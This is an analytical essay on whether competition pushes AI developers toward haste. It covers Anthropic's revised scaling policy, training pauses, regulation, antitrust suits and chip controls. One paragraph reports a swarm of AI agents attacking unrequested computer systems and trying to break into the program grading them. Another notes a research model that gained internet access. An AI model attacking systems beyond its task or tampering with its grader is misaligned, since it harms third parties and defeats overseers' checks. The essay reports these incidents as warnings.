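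Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem" and separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks every developer should do. For an AI system that could do the work of a large team of top researchers, Anthropic thinks the developer should make a strong argument that even the most capable governments could not use the system to cause a catastrophe. Acting alone, Anthropic promises ambitious security research, detailed records of its AI development, and reports that outside experts will review. It writes that it cannot guarantee safety at that level by itself.

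Three new commitments depend on Anthropic's competitors. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it loses the lead. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary. If only one competitor adopts a better precaution at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay. None of these commitments requires a delay in a close race against a careless rival, when stopping would hurt the company most.

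Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some asked why any other company should make such a promise. If other developers reason this way, a weaker promise could spread by imitation, as the original policy did.

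However, this is poor evidence of selection. Anthropic acted on what it expected rivals to do, as in a rational arms race. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused alone, "has not yet arisen". Its promise had not made it fall behind, and it did not say it was copying a more successful company.

### Has caution cost any developer its position?

Anthropic may have lost ground through caution. In 2022 it trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, quickly became the best-known AI company in the world, and already led the market when Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Anthropic almost certainly lost customers by waiting, but it continued to attract money and staff, and by December 2026 its public models were among the strongest available.

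The 2025 grades also give no sign that careful companies fall behind. The three companies with the highest grades, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had the three strongest families of public models in December 2026. If grades and success were unrelated, the chance that the same three of the seven companies would lead in both would be 1 in 35. But all three were already among the leaders when they were graded, and rich companies can more easily afford large safety teams, so success may have made them more careful, or at least better at writing plans.

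Amodei writes that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because they would have to know how the company would have done otherwise. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts the company and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances occasionally leave it no choice.

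Most recently, Anthropic delayed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and its security once finished. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling this delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's nearest rival were three months behind, a six-week delay would halve its lead. Amodei adds that no incident prompted the delay.

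In December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during the delay. The estimate concerns the danger to the world, and Anthropic could still lose more than three days of its own lead. But if the forecasters are roughly right, the delay is a weak test of what happens to a company that holds back, because Anthropic is holding back only a little.

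Investors did not seem to mind. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, to $98.85, after dipping below their initial public offering price of $83 the week before. In February 2023, by contrast, Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after an advertisement for Google's hurried new chatbot contained a factual error. A single day's share price is weak evidence of why investors bought or sold, but neither case fits the idea that they always reward haste.

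### Who pays when something goes wrong?

Competition does not always make a technology more dangerous. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying has become much safer even though airlines compete fiercely. Passengers care about safety, and an airline can lose its reputation after a single disaster. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed the airline's poor security and contributed to its bankruptcy. They add that nuclear power has also become safer, although some critics had expected competing suppliers to cut corners. Regulation accounts for much of the improvement in both industries.

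Airlines are a hopeful comparison for ordinary failures of AI, because a customer who gets wrong answers or loses private data can switch to another company. But a plane crash mainly endangers the airline's own passengers, while an AI catastrophe could kill people who never used the product and destroy the developer's rivals. Boudry and Friederich also acknowledge that AI has many more uses than a reactor and may fail in many more ways, which makes it harder to regulate.

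One recent accident shows that a company may lose little from an accident that warns of worse ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to break into the program that was grading their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take control of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He writes that every leading company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

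OpenAI has lost some time to safety problems. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some of its training. It then paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. These pauses show that an accident or near miss can slow down the developer that has one. Even so, OpenAI's public models were still among the strongest in November.

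Liability could make larger accidents more expensive for the companies that cause them. Mowshowitz and Amodei agree that new AI laws should not weaken companies' existing duty to pay for harm they cause through carelessness, and that this duty is not enough by itself. No company could pay for the worst catastrophes, so the fourth condition probably holds for those, though only partly for smaller harms.

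### Can anyone enforce a slower pace?

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in which they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace" AI development done by AI systems. In September Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

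Comparing what Anthropic does alone with what it wants from every developer gives a rough idea of how much competition matters. Amodei proposes a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. As Parekh notes, Anthropic's own voluntary wait is 14 days. Anthropic presents this shorter wait as a first step, so competition may not be the only reason for the difference.

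The federal government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Such an accord may help companies that already want to be careful, but it does little to remove the advantage of companies that don't.

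Three states have gone further. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Lawmakers built partly on the companies' own policies, as Williams and Freund note. A practice that one company started voluntarily has therefore become compulsory for its rivals.

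These laws have a limited effect on selection. A rule that costs every rival the same amount does not change who is ahead, but it does stop a company from gaining an advantage by dropping the required practice. Published reports may also help customers, insurers and job applicants tell careful companies from careless ones. The penalties are small, however. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company that has to comply. None of the three laws makes a company train its models more slowly, so speed remains an advantage.

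Antitrust law may also get in the way of a slowdown. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors when they publicly supported slower development. Amodei had asked the government to exempt safety talks from antitrust law, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for an exemption. Antitrust law exists because customers usually benefit when rivals cannot agree to compete less, and it was not designed for products that might endanger everybody.

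A national speed limit would also not apply to China. Amodei wants the United States to seek safety agreements with China while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips. He says the two governments have at least agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. In November 2026 the United States began to require licences for advanced chips in data centres, even those outside China, that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to these chips entirely.

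Chip controls could give American companies more time to be careful, but they also make it harder to tell whether competition selects for racing. If Moonshot, a Chinese developer, falls behind, the reason may be that it could not get chips, whatever its safety practices. In that case, its failure would not show other developers whether caution helps a company compete.

### Do companies race for other reasons?

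Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest a combined total of up to about $740 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres and equipment, according to Fortune. They invested about $410 billion in 2025. This is strong evidence of haste, but a company with no rivals might also build quickly if it expected enough customers. The spending can itself create pressure, because an idle data centre earns nothing and the shareholders who paid for it will want revenue. So far, the rise in Anthropic's share price suggests that investors can tolerate a short delay.

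The beliefs of AI companies' leaders are another explanation for racing. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", that AI will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. A leader who sincerely holds these beliefs has reason to continue even if caution would not hurt the company.

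The calls for a slowdown help to separate these explanations. A company confident in its own safety would have no reason to ask the government to slow it down along with everyone else. Amodei argued in September that coordinated pacing would allow time for safety work without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead. A company that sees the danger but does not want to slow down alone would be likely to make this argument, so ordinary strategic calculation fits Anthropic's behaviour better than confidence or blind imitation does. The same may not be true of companies that have not asked for a slowdown.

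Selection could still have influenced which beliefs the leaders of AI companies hold. Someone who thinks nobody can build advanced AI safely is unlikely to found a company to build it, and may leave one that does. The people who remain will tend to think that the risk is manageable, even if none of them changes their mind. Mowshowitz argues that Amodei "has to take this position", because only the belief that competent work can make the risk acceptable would justify Anthropic's strategy. Amodei had worked on the dangers of AI for years before he helped found Anthropic, so his job may be more a result of his beliefs than a cause of them. This would be selection among people more than among companies, and nobody seems to have measured it.

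### What can a few companies show?

Even perfect records of these companies would provide only weak evidence about selection. Suppose an observer could reliably divide seven developers into three careful ones and four hasty ones, and ranked them by success five years later. The strongest result in favour of haste would put all four hasty companies above all three careful ones. Luck alone would produce this ranking 1 time in 35. If the most successful careful company swapped places with the least successful hasty one, luck would produce a result at least that favourable to haste 2 times in 35, or about 6 per cent of the time, which most researchers would not call statistically significant.

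More years of data would help less than one might hope. A company that leads in one year usually starts the next with more money, chips and staff, so each year's ranking partly repeats the last. The seven companies also hire one another's employees and respond to the same news, which makes their results less independent.

Anthropic has published stricter promises than most of its rivals, has delayed products at least twice, and remains among the leading developers. This one case is enough to reject the claim that competition promptly eliminates any AI company that shows some caution. We don't know what would happen to a company that stopped for a year while its rivals continued, because no leading developer has tried it.

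Anthropic's new policy may eventually provide a better test. The company has promised to delay if it has a clear lead and cannot yet show that it has contained the risk. If it gains such a lead and delays as promised, that would suggest that it had been hurrying mainly because it feared rivals. If it continues at full speed despite a clear lead, there must be another reason, perhaps its investors, its leaders' beliefs, or habits it acquired during the race.
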